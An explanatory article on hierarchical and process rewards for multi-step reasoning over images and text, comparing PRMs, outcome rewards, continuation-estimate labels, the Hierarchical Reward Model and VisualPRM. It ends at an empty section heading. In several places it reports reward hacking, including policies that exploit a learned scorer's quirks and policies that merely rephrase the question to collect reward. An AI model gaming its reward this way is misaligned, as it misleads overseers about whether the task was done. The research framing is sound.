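# Hierarchical rewards for multi-step reasoning over images and text

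## What it means to reward a chain of reasoning at several levels

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text. When asked about a chart, a geometry figure or a photograph, it often writes out a chain of reasoning steps before it answers. Developers train much of this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores each chain and training makes high-scoring chains more likely. The score, called the reward, usually depends only on the final answer. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen methods for training models to reason over images, video or sound, twelve of which reward only the outcome.

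A hierarchical reward combines scores from two or more levels of the chain, such as one score for each step and another for the answer. It is meant to teach the model which parts of its reasoning were good, as well as whether the overall result was right.

### A chart question with one misreading

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in one year and 55 in the next, and a model must find the increase. The model writes four steps. In step 1, it misreads the first bar as 45. In step 2, it correctly reads the second bar as 55. In step 3, it subtracts 45 from 55 and gets 10. In step 4, it checks the first bar again, correctly reads it as 40, and answers 15.

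Steps 1 and 2 are perception steps, which state what the image shows. Step 3 is a reasoning step, which draws a conclusion from earlier statements. Step 4 mixes the two. Someone else might well have divided the chain differently, because each proposal has to define where one step ends and the next begins.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function that is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Here the answer is 15, so the reward is 1, although step 1 is false. A chain with both bars read correctly the first time would get the same reward. A process reward is a reward for an intermediate step, and the total for a chain is the sum of its step rewards. According to the textbook, outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a program can check answers, but they don't show why a chain failed. Process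 rewards give denser feedback but take more work to collect and are easier to hack. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task any better.

### What researchers found in text mathematics

Most of the vocabulary comes from work on text-only mathematics problems. No simple program can check an intermediate step of a written solution, so a trained model has to score it. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

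*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would match the reference. The process reward model (PRM) learned to predict whether all the steps so far were correct, using labels from human annotators who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

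The choice made little difference to final answers. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. The choice mattered more for the steps. Among the outcome-trained model's correct answers, 12.4% rested on at least one wrong step, even with an ORM picking the best of its samples. The figure was 3.8% for a model that started from human solutions and then used a PRM in both training and selection. In one solution, to a problem about face masks, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number. These step error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step and 22.8% if one objection was enough.

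The ORM was trained without step labels, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems from the MATH dataset and collected far more labels, about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, which they released as PRM800K. They used the resulting scores for best-of-N selection, not to train the solver. Best-of-N selection means sampling N solutions, keeping the one the scorer rates highest and checking its answer. (Some later work applies the same procedure to N candidates for the next step.)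 Their PRM rated a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Selection by PRM solved 78.2% of the test problems, beating both an ORM and a majority vote among the samples, and its lead grew with N. On about 230 questions from recent calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The PRM and the ORM had learned from different data, which makes that comparison less clear. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each part of a chain contributed to success or failure. A scorer that learns only that a long solution failed has to locate the error itself,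 whereas a step label marks where it is. They also saw no real conflict with the earlier result on GSM8K, since in their own data a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

### Scoring a step by where it leads

Collecting 800,000 human labels is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) did without them by defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a model completes the solution several times from that step, and a program checks the answers. The share of completions that reach the right answer is the continuation estimate, which papers usually call a Monte Carlo score. A soft label is that share, while a hard label records only whether any completion succeeded, though the threshold could be higher. Reinforcement learning with a PRM trained on such labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open language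 model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the PRM to select among the trained model's samples raised accuracy further, to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

For the chart question, suppose a model writes eight completions from each point in the chain. Six of the eight that start before the first step reach 15, so the estimated chance of reaching 15 from there is 0.75. Only two of the eight that start after the misreading do, so the estimate drops to 0.25.

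| Point in the chain | Content of the step | Continuation estimate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | | 0.75 | |
| After step 1 | First bar is 45 (false) | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| After step 2 | Second bar is 55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 55 − 45 = 10 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| After step 4 | First bar is 40, so the answer is 15 | 1 | +0.875 |

The gain of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, or gᵢ = vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁. A value label depends on the estimate after the step, and an advantage label depends on the gain. The gains in the table sum to −0.5 + 0 − 0.125 + 0.875 = 0.25, which is the final estimate minus the first, 1 − 0.75. The sum always equals this difference because each estimate in between is added once and subtracted once. A model therefore cannot increase its total gain by making a mistake and then repairing it.

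The way the total is divided among the steps is harder to justify. Step 4 earns 0.875 largely because the misreading in step 1 left so much to recover. If the first reading had been correct, the same last step would have earned little. Step 2 is true and the answer depends on it, yet it earns nothing, presumably because the completing model would have read that bar correctly anyway.

A continuation estimate measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a value model predicts later success, while a PRM should judge the current step. The two can differ because completions can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a right one. The team trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench,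 where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The PRM trained on 860,000 samples labelled by continuation estimates scored 40.1 out of 100. Training on the same samples labelled by a judge model, a general model prompted to judge whether each step is correct, raised the score to 46.5. Human labels gave 56.5 with fewer than a third as many samples.

In best-of-8 selection the order was reversed (65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%), and none of the three beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test. Best-of-N selection counts a right answer as a success even if some steps are flawed, as it would for the chart chain with its misreading, so it does little to penalize scorers that overlook flaws.

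*StructReward* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. If that model often rechecked bars, the estimate after step 1 would be well above 0.25, and the misreading would look nearly harmless.

### From scores to training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training a model with rewards. The policy, which is the model that writes the reasoning, samples several answers to the same question. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy answers the chart question four times and is right twice. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right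 answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. Training then reinforces the misread 45 as strongly as the correction in step 4. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this as the reason local errors of perception or reasoning are hard to correct through training.

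*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version. A PRM scores the end of every step, the method normalises those scores across the whole group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. This can still reward a mistake that the chain later repairs. If we use the gains from the table instead of the PRM's scores and skip the normalising, step 1 receives −0.5 + 0 − 0.125 + 0.875 = +0.25. The misreading in step 1 earns positive credit because its sum includes the gain from the later repair. The credit each step receives therefore depends on how the training method adds up the scores, as well as on the scores themselves.

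*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on the output of a learned PRM can exploit the PRM's quirks and collect reward for steps that are no better than before.

Researchers can test a scorer against human step labels before trusting it. Correct steps usually outnumber incorrect ones, so a scorer that approves every step can still have high accuracy. Macro F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 score for correct steps and the F1 score for incorrect steps. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of steps put in that class that belong there) with recall (the share of steps belonging there that the scorer found). *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses macro F1 for reasoning over images and puts random guessing at 50. InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model prompted to judge steps, scored 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on incorrect ones, so its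 macro F1 was 48.0, slightly worse than guessing.

### What images add

In a word problem, the premises are in the text, where both the solver and the scorer can read them. In a chart question, the model must first extract them from the image. Step 3 of the example is correct arithmetic and follows from steps 1 and 2, but it is wrong about the chart because no bar has a value of 45. A scorer that only compares each step with the text before it will accept both step 3 and step 1, since nothing in the text contradicts a first bar of 45. To catch the error, the scorer must check the image, and it may misread the bar too.

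Training on final answers can make the problem worse. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) describes a tendency towards "thinking over seeing", in which models receive little direct feedback on what they report from the image and come to rely on language instead. Text mathematics has no close counterpart, so results such as those of Lightman and colleagues do not carry over directly to reasoning over images and text.

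### What papers mean by "hierarchical"

Papers that call their reward hierarchical may have little else in common, because the levels can be of different kinds.

In some papers, the levels are lengths of text: a step, a group of steps, or the whole answer. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a scorer that learns from single steps and from runs of consecutive steps. In the chart example, step 3 leads to a wrong number, but the model corrects the mistake in step 4. Scoring the two steps together takes that correction into account.

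Other proposals divide the reward by skill, with one score for perception and another for reasoning. *PDCR* (2026) sorts the steps of a chain into these two groups and compares each group with its own baseline, so that the more numerous reasoning steps do not obscure the signal about perception. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) aims to determine whether a wrong answer came from the description of the image or from the reasoning. It would attribute the error in step 3 to the description, since the subtraction gives the right result, 10, for the bars as the model had described them.

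A hierarchy can also split a broad criterion into narrower ones. For example, whether a step is good can be split into whether it is true to the image, whether it follows from the earlier steps, and whether it brings the answer closer. A single step can meet some of these criteria and fail others. If the model had noted the colour of the bars, the remark could have been accurate but useless, and the reward's designer has to decide how much to reward such a step.

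## Scoring pairs of neighbouring steps: the Hierarchical Reward Model

The simplest level to add above a single step is a pair of neighbouring steps. Wang and colleagues add this level in their Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM), posted as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the Findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They work only on written mathematics, which they see as the one field with enough human step labels. They object that ordinary PRMs penalise a wrong step even when a later step corrects it, and argue that a scorer trained on both single steps and pairs should detect the correction.

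### A pair takes the label of its second step

An ordinary PRM learns from single steps. For a solution with T steps, where R gives the label of a piece of text, its training set is

D_PRM = {(sᵢ, R(sᵢ)) : 1 ≤ i ≤ T}.

The HRM's training set contains all of these and every merged pair of neighbours:

D_HRM = D_PRM ∪ {(sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁, R(sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)) : 1 ≤ i < T}.

In the first experiment, the single-step labels come from PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. Wang and colleagues work out the label of a pair from the labels of its two steps:

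| First step | Second step | Merged pair |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | Neutral or negative | Negative |
| Neutral or negative | Positive | Positive |
| Neutral or negative | Neutral or negative | Negative |

Each pair takes the label of its second step, with neutral counted as negative, so the first column doesn't affect the result. Merging therefore gives the scorer new inputs but no new judgements, including any about whether the second step repaired the first.

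In the chart question, the pair of steps 3 and 4 gets a positive label, as intended, because step 4 is correct. The pair of steps 1 and 2 also gets a positive label, although step 2 is about a different bar and does not correct the misreading in step 1.

Wang and colleagues counted neutral steps as negative because they observed that runs of neutral steps often make no progress, and they wanted to encourage concise reasoning. But the rule also gives a pair a negative label when one harmless remark follows a good step, so the label mixes correctness with progress. This may not matter much for selection. Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral steps both ways with their own PRM, and accuracy changed only from 78.2% to 77.4%.

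It is unclear how much new information the merged inputs add. Wang and colleagues describe the PRM's training steps as "conditioned on preceding context". If the scorer reads the whole solution up to and including the current step, then merging steps 3 and 4 gives it the same text and label as step 4 with its context, and only the boundary between steps changes. Elsewhere they write that the HRM bases its reward "solely on the current step", in which case merging adds one step of context.

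When Wang and colleagues use the HRM, it scores single steps, as a PRM does. It scores each candidate before the next step exists, so a later repair cannot raise a flawed candidate's score. The HRM can at most favour a repairing step when one appears, which the ordinary single-step label already encourages.

The human data probably contain few repairs anyway. Wang and colleagues used the first phase of PRM800K, about 40,000 labels or 5% of the total. In that phase, annotators rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, the annotators could write a step themselves. Labelled repairs should therefore rarely follow a negative step, and the third row of the table would consist mostly of positive steps that follow neutral ones.

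### Merging steps in a search tree

Wang and colleagues also built a version that needs only questions and final answers. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to grow a tree of partial solutions, where each node is a step. Each node's score is the share of solutions below it that reach the right answer, a form of continuation estimate. They then merge neighbouring nodes to produce extra training data, a method they call Hierarchical Node Compression.

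In the worked example, node A has two children, B with a score of 1 and C with a score of 0.5, so A scores their average, 0.75. A's parent has one other child, which also scores 0.75, so the parent scores 0.75. Compression joins A and B into a new node, A+B, and attaches it directly to the parent. The new node keeps B's score of 1, so the pair again takes the score of its second step. A is left with only C, and its score drops to 0.5. The parent now averages 0.75, 0.5 and 1, which is still 0.75.

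Wang and colleagues describe the effect as controlled noise. If a node has N children with independent scores, each with variance σ², the average score has variance σ²/N. Removing one child at random leaves the expected average unchanged but raises the variance to σ²/(N−1). The increase is small when N is large, but their trees had only five or six children per node, so the variance rises by 25% or 20%. In the example, A's label fell by a third although the step was the same. Noise like this might stop a scorer from fitting its labels too closely. The experiments don't show whether it did, because the HRM also had merged inputs and about 30% more training samples than the PRM.

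The method needs little extra compute once the tree exists. The search took about 2,457 hours on A100 GPUs, while the merging took about 30 minutes on a CPU. The extra samples increased the scorer's training time from about 84 to 120 GPU-hours.

### How well the HRM selects solutions

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an ORM, a PRM and an HRM on the human labels, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open language model. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote the solutions. The ORM chose among N complete solutions, whereas the PRM and the HRM chose among N candidates for each next step. The accuracies on the PRM800K test problems were as follows:

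| Candidates (N) | HRM | PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.700 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 0.711 | 0.644 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.744 | 0.611 | 0.655 |
| 16 | 0.800 | 0.588 | 0.655 |
| 24 | 0.800 | 0.577 | 0.633 |

Every figure in this table is a multiple of 1/90, truncated to three decimal places. For example, 0.677 is 61/90 and 0.577 is 52/90. Only about one in eleven three-digit decimals fits this pattern, so the test set almost certainly had about 90 problems, each worth 1.1 percentage points.

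The HRM was ahead of the PRM by only two problems at N = 2 (65 to 63), but by 20 at N = 24 (72 to 52). If we treat the two results at N = 24 as independent, that gap is about 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The changes between N = 2 and N = 24 are less certain. The HRM's rise from 65 to 72 is about 1.2 standard errors, and the PRM's fall from 63 to 52 is about 1.7.

The evaluation uses 90 test problems. Wang and colleagues argue that it already averages out random variation, citing the 800,000 labelled steps in PRM800K and the large number of candidates, but neither increases the number of test problems.

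The PRM's decline is not typical of PRMs either. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues used to select among complete solutions did better with a larger N. The ordinary PRM also improved in a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used labels from the tree search. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, accuracy rose from 0.477 at N = 2 to 0.722 at N = 512 with the PRM, and from 0.500 to 0.766 with the HRM.

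Across three solution-writing models and ten values of N, the HRM beat the PRM in 24 of 30 comparisons and tied in two. The scores are also multiples of 1/90, and the leads at N = 512 come to two, four and eleven problems. The 72-billion-parameter model did much worse here than in the first experiment, reaching only 0.511 with the HRM at N = 24. Wang and colleagues explain that the model had to fit its solutions into at most six steps with fixed headings, and that their program could not find the answer when a solution departed from this format. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model follows formatting instructions.

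Step boundaries may explain some of the HRM's large lead in the first experiment. The steps in PRM800K are single lines, but the test steps ran to the end of a formula and could cover several lines. Merged pairs are longer than single steps, so they may have resembled the test steps more closely. In the second experiment, training and test steps had the same kind of boundary, and the HRM's lead at N = 24 was only two to four problems. The labels also differed between the experiments, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that merging makes a scorer less sensitive to step boundaries.

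The results on larger test sets are more modest. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the HRM was ahead of the PRM at every N. Its lead peaked at 43 problems at N = 64 (0.742 against 0.656) and was 24 problems at N = 512 (0.736 against 0.688). Wang and colleagues call this a test outside the training domain, but MATH500 consists of problems that Lightman and colleagues held back from the same MATH dataset when they built PRM800K. GSM8K comes from a different source. There, the HRM scored 0.926 and the PRM 0.918 at N = 512, and the PRM was ahead at two smaller values of N. Wang and colleagues say the difference is small because a strong model can usually solve these problems in three steps or fewer, which leaves little to correct.

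### Whether the HRM resists reward hacking

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues concluded from the first experiment that the HRM is "the most robust to reward hacking". The ACL version says instead that the HRM gives the most stable and reliable evaluations, but still presents it as a remedy for reward hacking.

With more candidate solutions to choose from, a scorer is more likely to overrate a flawed one, and the PRM's decline in the first experiment may be an example. But the model that writes the solutions stays the same throughout, so it cannot learn which flaws get high scores. It could learn this in reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues did not do because they lacked the computing power.

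They did fine-tune a policy on good solutions from the tree search. To avoid reward hacking, they selected solutions with continuation estimates above 0.9 instead of using the HRM's scores. The HRM was therefore never tested on a policy trained to maximise its scores. Fine-tuning on the merged data didn't help the policy either. With the HRM selecting at N = 512, accuracy was 0.789 with merged data and 0.800 with unmerged data, a difference of one problem.

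### Credit for a step that repairs an earlier error

Researchers disagree about how to label a step that comes after a mistake. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by using labels only up to the first mistake, which kept the labelling work down and simplified the comparison with outcome labels.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the First Error* that this no longer works for models that write long chains and often correct themselves. They collected two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other each solution made a mistake and later fixed it. They measured how often existing PRMs recognised the solutions as correct. The best PRM recognised 98% of the flawless solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. Another dropped from 93% to 59%, and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels dropped from 79% to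 27%.

Their alternative is two rules for judging steps that come after an error. A step is wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts afresh with a sound approach. The rules are applied by a judge model, which has to be strong. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of the judgements by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, but only 66.8% of those by GPT-4o.

To measure the value of labels after the first error, Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at that error. In best-of-64 selection on MATH500, the first PRM reached 79.2% and the second 78.0%. When they added more truncated solutions until the number of labels matched, the second PRM also reached 79.2%. In this test, labels after an error were about as useful as the same number of labels from new solutions.

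Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, take the opposite view. They consider the correctness of a single step "ill-defined" after an error, because later steps inherit the mistake. They therefore label the whole solution up to each point, and once it is wrong, it stays wrong. If the model retracts something it wrote, they remove the retracted part and judge only the remaining reasoning, so a repair removes the error but receives no separate credit.

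The table applies these rules to the chart question.

| Step | Pair ending at this step, Wang and colleagues | Single step, Yang and colleagues | Solution so far, Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misreads the first bar | No pair yet | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2. Reads the second bar correctly | Positive | Neither rule fits | Wrong |
| 3. Subtracts the misread number | Negative | Wrong | Wrong |
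| 4. Corrects the misreading and answers 15 | Positive | Right | Wrong, or right once the retracted steps are gone |

Jia and colleagues train their scorer from final answers alone, so a repaired solution such as this one enters training as correct even though it contains an error. To measure the harm, they replaced 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled correct. The average score on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step, so it cannot show whether the scorer treats repairs sensibly.

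A correction can also be evidence against the step it corrects. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a judge model reads a step together with the rest of the solution and checks whether later corrections address an error that began in that step. In the chart question, the correction in step 4 would count against step 1, even though the final answer is right.

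### Longer groups and steps about images

Wang and colleagues merge only two steps because longer groups have many more possible combinations of labels. For example, they see no clear rule for labelling a group of four steps in which one is positive, two are negative and one is neutral. Their rule for pairs could easily be extended by giving a group of any length the label of its last step. But a group that covered the whole solution would then get the label of the final step, which is close to an outcome reward. A rule that gives proper credit for repairs would have to take into account how the steps relate to each other.

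This matters more for images because neighbouring perception steps are often independent, like the readings of two bars, while the steps of a derivation usually build on one another. A correct second reading doesn't correct a wrong first one, so a designer would have to decide which steps to group together. One option is to group statements about the same object, wherever they occur. In the chart question, that would connect steps 1 and 4, which are not neighbours.

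The designer would also have to decide how to treat descriptions that are true but don't help reach the answer. Under the rule for neutral steps, a model that carefully describes a chart before calculating would get negative labels for accurate statements. A correction such as "the first bar is 40" is a repair only if the image shows the bar at 40.

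## Labelling steps by where they lead: VisualPRM

In early 2025, there was no dataset for questions with images comparable to PRM800K, whose human labels researchers could use to train scorers for text. Wang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a different team from the one behind the HRM, built a dataset called VisualPRM400K, with labels derived from continuation estimates, and trained a scorer called VisualPRM on it. They also paid people to label a separate test set, VisualProcessBench. The preprint dates from March 2025, and the conference version is Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), *VisualPRM400K*.

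### From sixteen continuations to one label

The questions come from an existing collection covering charts, geometry, science diagrams, scanned documents and ordinary photographs. InternVL2.5 models wrote four solutions to each question. To save computation, Wang and colleagues limited each solution to 12 steps, merging the steps of longer solutions evenly. A 24-step solution would become 12 pairs of steps, each with one label.

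A model then wrote 16 continuations from the end of each step. A step counted as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. The resulting dataset has about 400,000 solutions with 2 million labelled steps, which implies some 32 million continuations. About 10% of the steps were labelled incorrect.

VisualPRM, which has 8 billion parameters, is trained on these labels formatted as a conversation. The first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later turn adds one step. The model answers each turn with a plus or a minus. A new solution's score is the average probability of a plus across its steps, computed in a single pass through the model.

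One entry in the dataset concerns the date in a scanned letter. The solution opens with "let's follow these steps", and 1 of 16 continuations from there succeeds. Three succeed after the next step, a generic plan to look for a date, and two after the words "Steps broken down". The fourth step finds "11/20" in the letter, and nine succeed. The last step gives 11/20 as the answer and gets an estimate of zero. The first four steps therefore count as correct and the last as wrong. Since the letter does contain 11/20, the reference answer was presumably another date or the same date in another form, and the step labels can be no more reliable than the check against that answer.

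### How a wrong step gets a positive label

Suppose a step is wrong, but each continuation from it still has a probability p of reaching the right answer. All 16 continuations fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, so the step gets a positive label with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

For p = 0.05 this is 0.56, so a wrong step from which the model recovers only once in twenty tries is more likely than not to count as correct. If a mistake leaves the model guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options, p is 0.25 and the result is 0.99, so the step will almost certainly get a positive label, however bad the mistake.

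In the chart question, two of eight continuations reached the correct answer despite the misread bar, so p is around 0.25 there too. All four steps in that chain have estimates above zero, so they would all get positive labels, including the false one.

A correct step can also get a negative label if the question is so hard that all 16 continuations fail. But in version 1.1 of the dataset, which has 565,096 solutions and 3.17 million steps, only 3.57% of the steps have a negative label, and only 7.67% of the solutions contain labels of both kinds (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*).

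### A test with human labels

VisualProcessBench can measure how much these errors matter. It contains 2,866 solutions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QvQ-72B-Preview and InternVL2.5-78B wrote for questions from five benchmarks. Thirteen people with university-level education spent three days labelling the 26,950 steps. They marked 16,585 as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral, meaning they contained no reasoning or added no information. Neutral steps don't count towards the score.

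The work took 39 person-days at about 37 dollars each, or roughly 1,400 dollars in total. Annotators labelled about 690 steps per person per day. Wang and colleagues reviewed about a tenth of each batch and sent batches with mistakes back to the annotators.

The task in VisualProcessBench is to find every wrong step, not only the first as in ProcessBench, because newer models sometimes correct themselves. The annotators therefore had to decide how to label later steps that build on an error. In one published example, the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 must form two numbers with the largest possible sum. The solution uses 54 and 32, although 52 and 43 would give more. The annotators marked the choice of numbers as incorrect, the addition 54 + 32 = 86 as correct, and the final answer of 86 as incorrect. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, the addition would be wrong because it builds on an error.

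Continuation labels cannot reliably reproduce this pattern. Once the solution has settled on 54 and 32, adding them correctly does not raise the chance of reaching the right answer. So a scorer can learn its training labels perfectly and still disagree with the people who labelled the test.

VisualPRM scored 62.0 macro F1, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash (62.3) and a little above GPT-4o (60.3).

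### Stricter thresholds and soft labels

Wang and colleagues got worse results when they required more than one success, an obvious way to reduce false positives. Macro F1 fell from 62.0 to 61.0, 60.7 and 60.2 as they required more than one, two and four successes. (Their table prints the lowest of these thresholds as 0.625, almost certainly a slip for 0.0625, or one in 16.) Accuracy in best-of-8 selection fell from 41.1% to between 40.0% and 40.5%.

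These losses are small, but Li and colleagues found them with two base models. When they required more than two successes, the score on VisualProcessBench fell from 65.1 to 63.0 for a scorer built on InternVL2.5-8B, and from 65.6 to 62.7 for one built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They explain that low estimates come from correct steps in hard questions as well as from lucky recoveries, and that a stricter threshold labels those correct steps as negative.

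The binomial distribution shows how bad this trade can be. The table gives the chance of a positive label for three kinds of step.

| Step | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Any success | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, recovery is rare | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.04 | Under 0.01 |
| Wrong, model guesses among four options | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
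| Correct, but the question is hard | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The strictest threshold removes nearly all the rare recoveries. It also rejects four out of five correct steps on the hard question, while more than a third of the guesses still pass. No threshold can rank the last two rows correctly, because the wrong step is more likely to lead to the right answer.

*MM-PRM* (2025) avoids the threshold by using the estimate as a soft label. The team argues that an estimate reflects the difficulty of the question and the uncertainty of the continuing model, as well as the correctness of the step, and that a hard label discards this information. They used a tree search to generate about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 school mathematics problems with images, and compared the two kinds of label in best-of-16 selection on 500 test problems. With averaged step scores, soft labels gave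 43.0% accuracy and hard labels 34.4%. The solving model got 33.9% without selection, so the scorer trained on hard labels added only 0.5 percentage points.

Li and colleagues found that soft labels instead lowered their score on VisualProcessBench, from 65.1 to 61.5 with InternVL2.5-8B and from 65.6 to 62.2 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They suspect that the scorer learned the random variation in the estimates.

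The difference may come from what the tests measured. *MM-PRM* measured how often the selected answer was right, and a scorer that predicts success well should do well on that test. Li and colleagues measured agreement with human judgements of single steps, where a correct step on a hard question should get a high score even if success is unlikely. The questions and the method of sampling continuations also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

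### Value labels or progress labels

All the labels so far are value labels. Wang and colleagues also trained a scorer on advantage labels, which record whether a step raised the estimate, left it unchanged or lowered it. This scorer did worse than the one trained on value labels, with a macro F1 of 55.0 against 62.0 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 37.4% against 41.1%.

They blame noise in the estimates, and a short calculation supports them. If a step leaves the true chance of success unchanged at one half, two independent samples of 16 continuations, one from before the step and one from after, will contain the same number of successes only 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the label will wrongly mark the step as helpful or harmful. The value label for the same step is almost certain to be positive. In the solution about the letter, the words "Steps broken down" count as harmful because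 three continuations succeeded before them and two after.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation. A correct step earns 0 for progress if it leaves the estimate unchanged, as reading the second bar does in the chart question. If the solution had read the first bar correctly and the estimate had risen from 0.75 to 1, the first step would earn +1 and the other three 0, for an average of 0.25. Human annotators would mark all four as correct, so even perfect advantage labels would fit VisualProcessBench poorly.

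The case for rewarding progress rests on search and training. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the benefit for search with an example in which a search over text solutions can keep only two candidates. One partial solution has a 0.60 chance of success, and its possible next steps lead to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. Another has a 0.30 chance, and its next steps lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. A search that ranks candidates by value (their chance of success) keeps those at 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first partial solution. It therefore keeps a step that lowered the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and drops the step that raised it most, from 0.30 to 0.50. Counting progress as well as value helps the search keep different approaches.

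Their proposed reward for a step is

Q + αA,

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A is the step's gain as measured by another model, called the prover, and α sets the weight of the gain. The prover must differ from the policy. Setlur and colleagues show that adding the policy's own gains to an outcome reward leaves the training update unchanged. A prover that is too weak fails after every step, and one that is too strong succeeds after every step, so in both cases the gains are close to zero. When they used the success rates of strong provers directly as rewards, training produced policies that only rephrased the question.

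As a starting point, they suggest a prover that samples K solutions from the policy and keeps the best. With perfect selection, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For K = 16, this is also the probability that a step gets a positive label in VisualPRM400K. Labelling a step by whether any of 16 continuations succeeds therefore amounts to testing whether a very strong prover could still solve the problem. In a search with the small language model Gemma 2B, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

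Setlur and colleagues tested the combined reward on text-only math problems with Gemma models of three sizes. Search guided by this reward was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N selection with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, the reward raised accuracy by more than 7 points over training on outcomes alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

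The comparison by Wang and colleagues doesn't contradict these results. They used the gains alone, without adding them to a measure of success or choosing a prover to complement the policy, and they ranked finished solutions instead of guiding a search. Some evidence also supports using progress labels to judge steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its own labels beat those of Setlur and colleagues by 11% and plain continuation labels by 22% on PRMBench, a test of step quality in text. Progress labels therefore did better than value labels there, the reverse of the VisualPRM result. Nobody has yet shown which order holds for images when the prover is well chosen.

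### How much VisualPRM improves answers

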